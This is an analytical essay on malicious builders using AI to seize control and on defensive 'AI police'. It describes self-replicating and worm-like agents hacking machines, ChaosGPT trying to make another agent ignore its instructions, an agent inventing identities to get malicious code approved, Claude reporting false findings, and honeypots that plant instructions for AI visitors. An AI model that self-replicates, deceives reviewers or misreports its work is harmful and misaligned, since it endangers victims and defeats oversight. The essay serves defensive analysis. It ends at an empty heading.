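# Deliberate misuse of powerful AI to seize control, and whether defensive AI can contain it

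## The threat of a malicious builder and the proposal of an AI police

A malicious builder is a person or group that, out of greed, ideology or mischief, deliberately sets a capable AI system to do serious harm, up to and including seizing control. A hostile AI is any AI system pursuing harmful goals, whether its builder gave it those goals or it acquired them by accident. Fear of malicious builders has led to the proposal of an AI police, a set of defensive AI systems that would find, contain and remove hostile AIs. It would have authority over machines but not over people.

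Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, proposed an AI police in 2018, in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*. He wrote that AI "will empower bad actors as much as anyone", and so society "will need AI police" to catch the criminals. He also called them the Turing police, a name from William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer*.

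Domingos wrote little else about the AI police in the essay, and he did not explain who would run them or how they would recognise a target. Much of the essay concerns "digital doubles", software models of individual people that would negotiate with car dealers and do job interviews on their owners' behalf. A new kind of company, a "data bank", would hold each person's model and keep anyone from using it against its owner. The crime he addressed most directly was therefore closer to identity theft than to conquest.

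He is generally optimistic about AI. In the same essay, he wrote that AI is no more likely to turn on people than a hand is to slap its owner. He reasoned that learning algorithms pursue goals that people program, that these goals stay fixed while the system improves, and that people can check whether the results respect the limits they set. If so, the remaining danger comes from the people in charge. The malicious builder becomes the central problem, because an AI system that reliably does what its builder wants will also do so for a builder who wants control.

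Domingos had been saying something similar since his book *The Master Algorithm* came out in 2015. In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Our Lives*, he told Worrall (2015) that he expected citizens under state surveillance to have their own learning algorithms to defeat the ones watching them, since any technology "can be used by both sides". When Der Spiegel (2018) said his book warned of the technology in the wrong hands, he agreed that there were dangers.

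The World Economic Forum's *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine* (2016) describes researchers who tried to profile the likely perpetrators. They named militaries building cyber-weapons, governments seeking hegemony, corporations seeking a monopoly, hackers, doomsday cults, and psychopaths who want a place in the history books. A police force is a natural answer to a hacker or a cult, but much less so to a government, which might control the police.

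### Learning systems, agents and open-weight models

Domingos explained to Worrall that in traditional programming, a person has to tell the computer in detail what to do. A learning system instead works out its own procedure from data. Someone building a spam filter this way gives the system messages labeled as spam or not spam, rather than a description of spam, and the system adjusts itself until its guesses match the labels.

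Today's leading AI models are built with deep learning, which trains a large network of simplified artificial neurons by strengthening some connections between them and weakening others. The strengths of these connections are the model's parameters, or weights, and after training they form a large file of numbers. Anyone who has the file, the software to run it and enough computing hardware can use the model.

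An AI model on its own only produces output, such as text. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a bank account, so that it can carry out many steps by itself. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio ties the risk of losing control to AI systems that act in the world with no human checking whether their actions are acceptable. A malicious builder might choose that arrangement because an agent can do work that would otherwise require accomplices, who could refuse or reveal the plan.

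An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor what customers ask for, refuse some requests and close accounts. Once the weights are public, the developer has none of these controls over people who run their own copies, and it cannot recall the copies. Users can also train the model further, which can weaken any refusal behavior the developer trained into it.

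Domingos leaned towards openness. The "master algorithm" of his title is a single method that could learn anything from data. Kehr (2023), reviewing *The Master Algorithm*, welcomed his plea to release it as open source if anyone finds it. A learning method differs from a trained model, but the policy fits his view of bad actors. If everyone gets the tool, criminals get it too, and the AI police are there to counter them.

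### Misuse, accident and misalignment

A self-driving car can go wrong in three ways, and Domingos's essay has examples of the first two. The first is an accident, in which the car has the right goal but mistakes a person crossing the street for a windblown plastic bag. The second is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. For example, a passenger tells the car to reach the airport on time at all costs, and the car takes the instruction literally. The third is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, such as an owner sending the car into a crowd.

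The scene in the street could look the same in all three cases, but the remedies have little in common. Better sensors and more training data help prevent the accident. Domingos gives "obey the rules of the road" as an example of a constraint that people can impose and then verify. Such a constraint helps with the car that takes its instructions too literally, but an owner who wants to hit the crowd will remove it.

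The distinction also determines whether the developer will help the defenders. When OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment in 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI had not wanted this to happen. A developer in that position wants the agents stopped, has records of what they did and can usually shut down the computers they run on. A malicious builder has the same records and control over the computers, but will use both against the investigators.

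Much of the standard reassurance about AI assumes a careful builder. A public argument from September 2019, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, illustrates this. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued in an opinion piece that intelligence does not bring with it a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied with a toy model. A robot earns reward only by fetching coffee, a human has some small chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody programmed it to be malicious.

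LeCun made five points in return:

- The robot's interest in its own survival ends once it has delivered the coffee.
- Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine open-ended goals with no safeguards.
- A competent designer would include a way to add new safeguards later.
- Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs leave it open to physical attack.
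- A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources.

Leaving out the safeguards, he added, would be like building a car without brakes, and why would anyone be so stupid?

A malicious builder wouldn't have to be stupid to leave out the safeguards, because he could do it on purpose. Three of the defences on LeCun's list depend on the builder: a limited goal, safeguards and a means of correction. A malicious builder won't supply them, which leaves only attacking the machine physically and using another machine against it. The defence against deliberate misuse therefore has to come almost entirely from outside the hostile system. Outside defences would have to do much more than LeCun intended, since he proposed the second machine as a backstop for the unlikely event that the safeguards failed.

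Bengio raised this gap at the time, asking how anyone can guarantee that no one will act stupidly, or more likely greedily, and unleash dangerous AI, even if engineers can prevent misalignment. LeCun's answer, so far as he gave one, was that laws already restrain people and companies and that defensive AI could restrain machines. He also wrote that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". He meant this to reassure people about accidents, but it is less reassuring about people who might design such a threat deliberately.

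### Why a police and not an army

Zador imagined "protector robots" whose only purpose would be to stop other robots from killing people, and which would be at least as well armed as the robots they guarded against. Russell found this terrifying. Bengio, summing up the discussion, called them defensive military robots. LeCun objected that they would be like law enforcement, and that their "jurisdiction" would be "strictly AI systems, not humans".

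Calling the defenders "police" assumes that hostile AI will be rare and comparatively weak. A police force can get by with light weapons and modest numbers because it is stronger than almost anyone it has to arrest and most of the population isn't fighting it, whereas an army expects to meet an equal.

Some safeguards are built into a single product, such as LeCun's brakes or the training that leads a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a weapon. They cover only the product in which a developer puts them. An AI police would also have to deal with systems whose owners never asked for it and may be trying to keep it out.

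The proposed defensive AI is more like a police force than an immune system. An immune system works inside one body, reacts to whatever looks foreign, and answers to nobody. Security software on a company's own network is similar. Police cross from one person's property to another's under written rules, and ideally there is somebody to complain to when they get it wrong.

LeCun's limit on jurisdiction is attractive, but I don't think — and here the proposal needs human help — 

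it can stand alone. Deleting a hostile AI leaves its builder at liberty, perhaps with another copy of the weights, so human police still have to make the arrest. Domingos's phrase about catching AI criminals leaves it open whether he meant the machines or the people. And every machine belongs to somebody. A defender that wipes a hostile AI from a hospital's server has done something to the hospital.

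Gibson's Turing police had no such limit. In the novel they exist to stop any AI from growing more intelligent, and ITPro's *Why Neuromancer's warnings could shape tomorrow's laws* quotes a character who says that every AI "has an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead" for this purpose. They also arrest humans. Pesce's *Turing Police* reproduces the scene in which they charge Case, the hacker at the centre of the story, with "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence". According to George Mason University's course notes *Neuromancer Part 4*, the AI Wintermute kills the officers holding Case with a robotic microlight aircraft and a robot gardener.

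The name is odd because it comes from a novel in which the police force claimed power over people and lost to the machine it was policing. The novel is not evidence, however, about what real defenders could do.

### From speculation to products

In 2019 LeCun himself did not think the matter urgent. He wrote that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous AI system of non-trivial intelligence, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". By 2026 agents were in wide use, and executives were offering defensive AI as the answer to a crisis.

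*The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026), published by Axios on 29 September 2026, reported that industry executives and researchers regarded more AI as the surest solution. It followed news that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic AI security incidents, when the public had known of only dozens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just announced an open-source platform, involving more than 100 other companies, to monitor AI agents and potentially quarantine them. Microsoft, Cisco, Google and CrowdStrike had released AI models for cybersecurity, and Palo Alto Networks had a service that used both frontier and open-weight models to find security flaws. Companies had also proposed a framework for reporting incidents and preserving records, similar to a flight recorder for agents.

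The case for an AI police rests partly on speed, since hackers and rogue agents now move faster than human teams can respond, and partly on the difficulty of writing rules in advance. One executive compared the job to keeping a teenager in at night. A parent can forbid leaving by the doors, the garage and the windows, but will not think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall. On this view, AI can help anticipate methods that people would not think to forbid.

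Some of the people arguing for an AI police have a commercial interest in it. An analyst whom Bomey and Sabin quote points out that running security agents alongside ordinary ones creates new computing work, and Nvidia sells the chips that do such work. Huang's argument was more modest than the headline. "We all need to hope that it's an engineering problem," he said, because otherwise it has no solution. The reporters add that some security teams are already overwhelmed, and that humans will still have to set the defensive agents' goals.

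The defensive products of 2026 also differ in a more basic way from what Domingos and LeCun proposed. They mostly protect the people and companies that use them, and none of those in this report has the authority an AI police would need over an AI system that a stranger runs on the stranger's own computers. A platform that monitors agents covers only the agents of those who install it, and a malicious builder will not install it. Software that finds flaws in a company's network makes that company harder to attack, but it does nothing about a hostile AI running somewhere else.

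Whether anyone should build an AI police, and how much safety to expect from it, depends on what it could do against a builder who is hiding a powerful AI, has removed all its safeguards and may have copied it to many places. The questions are whether the AI police could find and defeat the hidden system, and whether it could be trusted.

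## What a malicious builder would need in order to seize control

In April 2023 someone instructed an AI agent to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The agent, ChaosGPT, was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a free program that uses a language model to break a goal into steps and carry them out. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* identifies the model as GPT-3.5, which ran on OpenAI's servers.

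According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons and settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. It then decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers with similar interests. It also enlisted a second AI agent, which replied that it worked only for peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick that agent into ignoring its instructions, failed, and went back to searching. When Vice published its article, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

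The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* attributed ChaosGPT's failure to a lack of both intelligence and means. Agents at the time struggled with long plans and repeated mistakes. A better planner would have failed too, because knowing which bomb is the biggest does not help anyone obtain it. ChaosGPT also depended on OpenAI's computers for every step, so OpenAI could have ended the project by closing an account.

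A serious attempt to seize control would need at least five things that ChaosGPT lacked:

- a capable model without working safeguards
- enough computing power to run it
- the ability to spread to other machines and stay on them
- money or human helpers
- a route from control of computers to control of institutions or physical force

A builder who has plenty of one resource may need less of another. A general plotting a coup already has soldiers, for example, and might want AI only for surveillance and planning.

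### A capable model without working safeguards

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) point out in *Unethical Research* that a malicious builder would often need only to invert the usual safety advice, rather than invent a dangerous AI system from nothing. For example, the builder could deliberately release an untested system onto the internet or put one in charge of power plants, as careless developers might do by mistake.

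They thought secrecy would help such a builder most. Closed-source software would hide the work from outsiders. If governments tried to set up an international board to vet AI projects, the builder could stir up public doubt about the dangers, or bribe one small country to stay out of the treaty. They were less sure about openness. Published code lets more people find and fix problems, but it also lets people who could never have built a dangerous AI make one by modifying a safe one.

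Ten years later, conversion looks like the easier route. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites figures indicating that by late 2025 open models accounted for about a third of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual protections and argues that they fail against someone who controls an open-weight model.

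The strongest models mostly run on companies' own servers, so a malicious builder has to get past the company to use them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that did so for a while. Anthropic identified the group as Chinese and state-sponsored. Its operators lied to Claude, Anthropic's model, about who they were and what the work was for. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

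Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it and closed accounts as it identified them. Claude's training to avoid harmful work had failed, but the company could still see the activity and cut it off. Someone who runs an open-weight model avoids this supervision, but usually has to use a weaker model.

That weakness may still be a real protection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Only one involved the company's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and it was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a stronger model's output. Anthropic can count only the misuse it catches, and only on its own models. Still, no one has publicly demonstrated an unsafeguarded model planning and carrying out a takeover.

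### Computing power and the ability to spread

Running one copy of a capable model is cheap. AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) puts the cost of renting a suitable GPU for a small open-weight model at one to two dollars an hour, and the price of a given level of capability keeps falling. Running thousands of copies is harder, because a large rental produces bills and records, and the cloud provider can cancel it. A malicious builder therefore has a reason to steal computing power, which requires an agent that can break into other people's machines and install itself there.

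Air and colleagues tested whether agents could do this. They gave each agent one instruction: break into a particular machine and install a full working copy of an AI model there, together with the software that lets it act as an agent. No human helped during a run. The researchers counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. Some of their results against the same target were:

| Model | Runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
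| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Only the Qwen models replicated themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model. Their scores measure how well a strong agent can install another developer's model.

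The paper's headline rates exclude runs in which the model refused. This is probably right for an open-weight model, because its user can train the refusals away. Users can't do that with a model on a company's servers, so the lower rates that include those runs are more informative there.

The researchers then started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn. Each copy broke into the next machine through a different weakness, installed itself there and passed on the original instruction. The agents spread across the four machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

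This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. In separate tests inside a contained network, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first link of a chain, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. These rates again exclude refusals. With only one attempt per link, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

But a copy can try again, and many copies can try at once. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next. Older worms, such as WannaCry in 2017, carried a fixed set of techniques, and patching the flaws they relied on could halt them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an AI model to work out a new approach for each machine. The model was an ordinary open-weight one from 2025, small enough to run on a single GPU, and they did not train it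 further.

They released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. On average, it correctly identified a weakness on 31.3 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and installed working copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Only 44% of individual break-in attempts succeeded, mostly because the model wrote faulty code. The worm still spread because other copies kept retrying the machines where earlier attempts had failed.

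The worm could also use information published after its model was trained. The researchers set up three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026. Given the public advisories, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

To save hardware, Guan and colleagues ran the AI model on a shared pool of GPUs during the main experiment, so the worm may have spread faster than it would have using only captured machines. In a separate test, the worm installed a working model on a machine with its own GPU in 22 of 32 attempts. This result is the basis for their claim that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, since the victims supply the computing power.

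Both experiments made things easy for the attacker. The researchers planted a weakness in every target, and neither set of targets had the defences of a well-run company. Air and colleagues told the agent which machine to attack, and left login details where real web applications rarely keep them. In the worm experiment, every machine could reach every other, while many real networks have internal barriers.

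Only a small fraction of internet servers have suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable ones would probably be the main bottleneck outside a laboratory. Neither experiment showed an AI system stealing enough computing power to run a large population of strong models.

Staying on a machine is a separate problem from reaching it. Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that if defenders disabled some copies, the rest could keep working and reinfect cleaned machines. But nobody tried to remove the worm during the experiment, so we can't tell from it how fast defenders would have to be. The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network.

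### Money and human helpers

The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how far AI can replace skilled accomplices. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at a pace no human team could match. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

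People still chose the targets, decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, and approved what to steal. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

By 2026 criminals were using AI in a similar way. Hindustan Times' *Phishing, weapons and spying* describes an attack on a software provider in which hackers took the data of about 200 of its customers. The attack lasted about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks* reports that in the same set of cases, people mostly still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

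Such crime could also fund something more ambitious. Zhuo and colleagues argue that an AI attacker doesn't need expertise to make money. If each attempt costs almost nothing, the attacker can target thousands of victims and profit from the few attempts that work.

There is much less evidence that an AI system could finance a long campaign by itself or recruit people to a cause. Neither of the 2026 replication experiments tested this, and ChaosGPT could not persuade another chatbot. Stolen passwords would also not be enough to hold a ministry or a power company, because someone would have to get thousands of employees to keep coming to work and obeying orders.

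### From computers to institutions and physical force

The last requirement has the weakest evidence. Pistono and Yampolskiy thought a malevolent AI would avoid open violence for as long as it could, because armed action is hard to hide and gives people time to organise. They imagined that it might instead sell cheap services to companies until whole industries depended on it, or operate through ordinary-looking firms whose employees did not know who was in charge. It might also lobby for favourable laws, or spread false information to turn governments against one another and bring about coups.

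People have lobbied, hidden behind companies and staged coups, so none of this is absurd. But Pistono and Yampolskiy were speculating, and much of their argument assumes an AI so capable that it can predict what would arouse suspicion and avoid it. They also draw some conclusions too quickly. For example, they note that officers and even civilians have breached security around nuclear weapons, and conclude that a sufficiently advanced AI could do so "with ease". But someone who gets past the security at a nuclear site is still far from being able to launch a missile.

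Real worms have damaged institutions without giving the attackers control of them. Guan and colleagues note that the WannaCry worm disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, and that another worm, NotPetya, caused more than $10 billion of damage later that year. An attacker who can switch off a service has some power to extort its owner, but the owner can rebuild the computers, call the police or go back to paper.

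Work on weapons is the closest thing to physical force in the recent record. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse As Top Safety Researchers Resign* (2026) says that Anthropic found six cases in which people used Claude to help build software for conventional weapons, including missiles, armed drones and bombs. Anthropic found five more cases in which the work could have supported the development of biological weapons. Hindustan Times reports that in one of the conventional weapons cases, someone in China used Claude to work on an anti-torpedo system intended for the Chinese navy. People directed the work in these cases, and the Chinese navy already had physical force.

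Biological weapons are a special case because someone could use them to kill many people without controlling an institution. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Such help would matter most to a builder who wants destruction, since a pathogen gives its maker no obvious way to govern the survivors.

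### Four kinds of malicious builder

Pistono and Yampolskiy listed eleven kinds of people and organisations that might create a malevolent AI. Besides the armies, hackers and cults already mentioned, their list includes depressed people seeking "suicide by AI", sceptics who ignore precautions to prove that AI is harmless, and unethical safety researchers who want to secure their funding. A more useful way to judge what an AI police would face is to sort builders by motive and resources into four groups: pranksters, criminals, ideologues and well-funded groups.

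A prankster, such as the person behind ChaosGPT, wants attention or amusement and has little money. The danger from pranksters depends almost entirely on the tools they can get. The person behind ChaosGPT gave an absurd goal to a weak model. Someone with the same motives and a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built could do real damage, and might be unable to stop it.

Criminals have more skill and a steady income, but most have little reason to seize control of a society. They want victims who can pay and a working banking system so they can spend the money. A criminal might still build much of what a takeover would need, such as a network of captured machines, and then sell it or lose control of it.

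An ideologue may accept losses that would deter a criminal, including his own death. Anthropic lists politically motivated individuals among the people behind the hacking it stopped, although hacking for a cause is far from an attempted takeover. The ideologues who most resemble the fictional villain, such as members of a doomsday cult, might not need to control any institution if their aim is destruction. They usually lack resources, and would have to find skilled people who share their beliefs unless AI can do those people's work.

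A well-funded group, such as a government, an army or a large company, can meet most of the requirements without stealing anything. It can buy computing power, pay staff and train its own models. Some governments also have police and soldiers, so they can more easily turn control of computers into physical force. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had a state sponsor and used AI to collect secrets, as states have long done. A builder that already has a lot of power may therefore have the best chance of seizing control.

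AI is making the four groups harder to tell apart by technical skill. CyberScoop, citing Anthropic's account of misuse in 2026, reports that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. In one operation in that account, Chinese undergraduates ran a workshop for developing break-in tools. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*, which covers an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, also reports that attackers now use AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

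### Whether the builder would have to belong to a law-abiding organisation

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that a malicious builder would ever have a dangerous enough AI. Training a leading model takes huge sums of money, specialised staff and whole data centres. The organisations with these resources are large companies with lawyers, shareholders and reputations to protect, and anyone secretly planning to conquer the world would have to hide it from many colleagues. On this view, anyone able to build such a system would work for a law-abiding organisation that would stop them from misusing it.

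Anthropic's strongest models almost never appear in its misuse cases, which suggests that companies can, at least for now, keep their best systems away from most malicious users.

But a malicious builder can obtain a model without training one. Both teams behind the 2026 replication experiments downloaded public open-weight models instead of training their own, and the software around those models supplied much of what else was needed. The sceptic may be right about the newest models, but what only a large company could build one year may be free the next. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs in the experiment by Air and colleagues. About a year later, a model that anyone could download and run on a single GPU succeeded in 33%.

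A large organisation also might not obey the law. Militaries and governments come first on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list, and a state can break another country's laws while obeying its own. Even in a careful company, one employee might misuse a model or leak its weights.

Bengio's question in the 2019 debate about how to guarantee that no single human unleashes a dangerous AI is therefore still unanswered. He said the worry did not depend on superintelligent AI, and he thought the problem would grow as AI concentrated more power in one person or organisation, so his fear included the large organisations in the sceptic's argument.

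"No single human" is a demanding standard because the chance of misuse grows with the number of people who have a dangerous AI. Suppose that *n* people or organisations have one, and each has the same small probability *p* of deliberately misusing it, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, that probability is about 1% with ten organisations and about 63% with a thousand people. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the sceptic's argument relies on *n* staying small. The Center for AI Safety made a similar point about ChaosGPT, that once an AI can cause severe harm, it takes only one person to ask it to do so.

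The number *n* should include only people who both want to do harm and could carry it out. Many people may already be able to release a worm into a poorly defended network, but close to none may be able to seize a government, outside the governments and armies that have force of their own. Bengio's question becomes more pressing as people who can release a worm acquire what they would need to seize a government.

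The laws that LeCun cited in reply can lower *p*, because most people don't want to go to prison. The laws have less effect on someone who expects to go undetected, and whether that expectation is reasonable depends on how well defenders can find a hidden AI system.

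## Detecting a hostile AI

Outsiders are very unlikely to notice a hostile AI that stays on its builder's own computer and contacts nobody. An attempt to seize control would be harder to hide, because the AI would need other people's machines, more computing power, money and perhaps helpers, and getting any of these would bring it into contact with someone who might notice it. No single company or government office sees all of these contacts, so an AI police would have to rely on many observers.

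### Where a hostile AI is visible

If the builder uses a model on a company's servers, that company is best placed to detect an attack, because it can read the customer's instructions, the model's answers and the commands the model tries to run, and connect them to an account. Anthropic could map the 2025 espionage campaign because so much of it ran through Claude. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues call this "origin-point detection" in *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* (2026), since the company may notice an attack before it reaches the victim. They expect the advantage to shrink as attackers divide their work among several models, because each company then sees only a fragment that may look harmless. In one campaign against the Mexican government, attackers used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

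A cloud provider, which rents out computers, sees less detail. It knows who pays, how many processors the customer uses and how much traffic goes in and out, but it doesn't normally read the customer's instructions to a model. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think providers could still recognise some hostile activity from unusual patterns of computing, even when it comes from open-weight models on rented machines. Heavy use alone is weak evidence of hostile activity, because many lawful customers run models day and night.

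Security software on the attacked network records logins, commands, file changes and connections between machines. Some of it looks for signatures, such as a file or an internet address known from earlier attacks. Other software learns what is normal on the network and flags departures from it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect both methods to work less well against agents that behave differently in each attack. A company's own agents can also make an intruder harder to spot, since an agent that administers computers uses many of the same tools. Defenders may also have very little time. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 29 minutes between an intruder's entry and its first move to another machine, and a fastest case of 27 seconds.

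Defenders have further chances to detect a hostile AI when it moves money or recruits people, though the evidence here is thin. Banks already have to verify their customers and look for money laundering, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest extending those rules so that banks also check which person is responsible for an agent. An AI that needs human help has to persuade people, and any of them can refuse or report it. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece, describes an agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project during a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent invented identities to win approval for the code, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

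Much of this visibility disappears if the builder runs an open-weight model on his own machines, because no company receives the instructions and no cloud provider sees the computing. Defenders then have to detect the AI from the networks it enters, the payments it makes and the people it approaches. If it steals computing power, the owners of those machines may also notice.

An AI that only helps its builder plan, or that is waiting for an order, may do nothing that defenders can detect from outside. Defenders therefore have a much better chance of finding a hostile AI once it acts than beforehand. Inspecting private machines would make early detection more likely, but it would mean monitoring everyone who owns one.

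### Detection in depth

Mittelsteadt and colleagues, most of whom work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, start from the fact that no observer sees enough. They propose "detection in depth", in which defenders combine evidence from three layers:

- The identity layer establishes who or what an agent is when it enters a system.
- The environmental layer watches what the agent does there.
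- The information-sharing layer combines reports from many organisations, so that events that look harmless separately can reveal a campaign.

Part of their case rests on modelling by Lohn, published by Georgetown University, in which modest improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success. An intruder that meets several barriers has to keep trying, and each attempt gives defenders another chance to notice it. If defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing each attempt, an intruder that needs 20 attempts has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting through unnoticed. If the chance of noticing each attempt rises to 10%, the intruder's chance falls to 12%. These numbers are invented, but the worm that Guan and colleagues built failed at more than half of its break-in attempts, so defenders can realistically look for repeated attempts.

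Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose agent IDs for the identity layer, which are lasting credentials that agents present to every service they use. Each ID would name the agent's operator and list what the agent may do, and a registry would let others check or cancel it. In their example, a hospital's agent has permission only to submit insurance claims. When it starts asking for a patient's past records, the insurer blocks it and contacts the hospital, which discovers that someone has hijacked the agent.

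Agent IDs would work best against the hijacking of honest agents. A malicious builder has no reason to register their agents, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that agents running on attackers' own models would mostly carry no ID. But if most lawful agents had IDs, a missing one would at least be a reason to look more closely. Microsoft and Cloudflare already offer partial versions, but dozens of incompatible designs are competing, and nobody yet knows how many hostile agents a shared system would expose.

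The environmental layer has more evidence behind it. One of its tools is the honeypot, a decoy such as a fake server or password that no legitimate user has reason to touch. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, adapted an existing honeypot to detect AI agents. The researchers added instructions to the text that visitors received. A language model might obey these instructions, but a person or an ordinary program would probably ignore them. The researchers also measured how quickly each visitor replied.

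By early 2026, the honeypot had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts. Palisade identified 14 possible AI agents among them and used both methods to confirm three. The low count may mean that few autonomous agents were attacking real systems, but the honeypot received only a small part of the world's traffic, and most of what it received was probably routine scanning for easy targets. This approach also misses human attackers who use AI as an assistant.

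Honeypots could be useful against a self-sustaining AI in particular. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing them near things such an AI would need, including GPU clusters, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. They describe this as speculative.

The environmental layer also includes automated triage, in which AI sorts alerts and decides which deserve attention. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a controlled test in which analysts with AI assistance finished investigations 45% to 61% faster, and more accurately, than analysts without it. In a simulated exercise, an AI assistant cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes and halved the number of alerts people had to review. Independent evaluations in working security centres are still scarce.

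Giving a language model all of a network's records does not work. When Boboila and colleagues tried this, even the best model they tested was several times too slow, and only 3.8% of its findings were correct. They estimated the cost at $37 million a year. Their system, BlueSTAR, first condenses the records into a short list of suspicious signs. Fixed rules then deal with familiar attacks, and a language model looks for connections that the rules miss.

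Boboila and colleagues tested BlueSTAR on two networks of real computers and industrial controls, using seven attack sequences drawn from actual intrusions. In one attack, the warning signs were too noisy for fixed rules. The rules alone protected none of the five assets, while the full system protected all five. This is good evidence that AI can help detect an intruder it has no specific rule for. But the study excluded attackers that adapt to the defender, as a capable hostile AI might. The system also checks the network only at intervals, and the researchers warn that a clean result does not prove that nothing happened between checks.

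Safety filters may also stop defenders from using AI to investigate an attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reports that after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, filters on commercial models blocked staff from analysing the attackers' commands. The filters could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people planning one.

The information-sharing layer is mostly a plan. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want AI companies to publish security alerts in a common format, because current reports come out slowly and often omit details that other defenders could use. They also propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, through which AI companies and cloud providers around the world would pool signs of hostile agents. They base it on the Global Signal Exchange, which pools signs of fraud and has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million. About 60% of the signals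 it shares are new to the organisations that receive them. These figures are an encouraging sign that companies are willing to share, but recognising an unfamiliar AI attack from scattered evidence may be much harder than passing on the address of a fraudulent website. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that even a well-run exchange would receive little information about an open-weight model running on private machines.

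### Rare targets and false alarms

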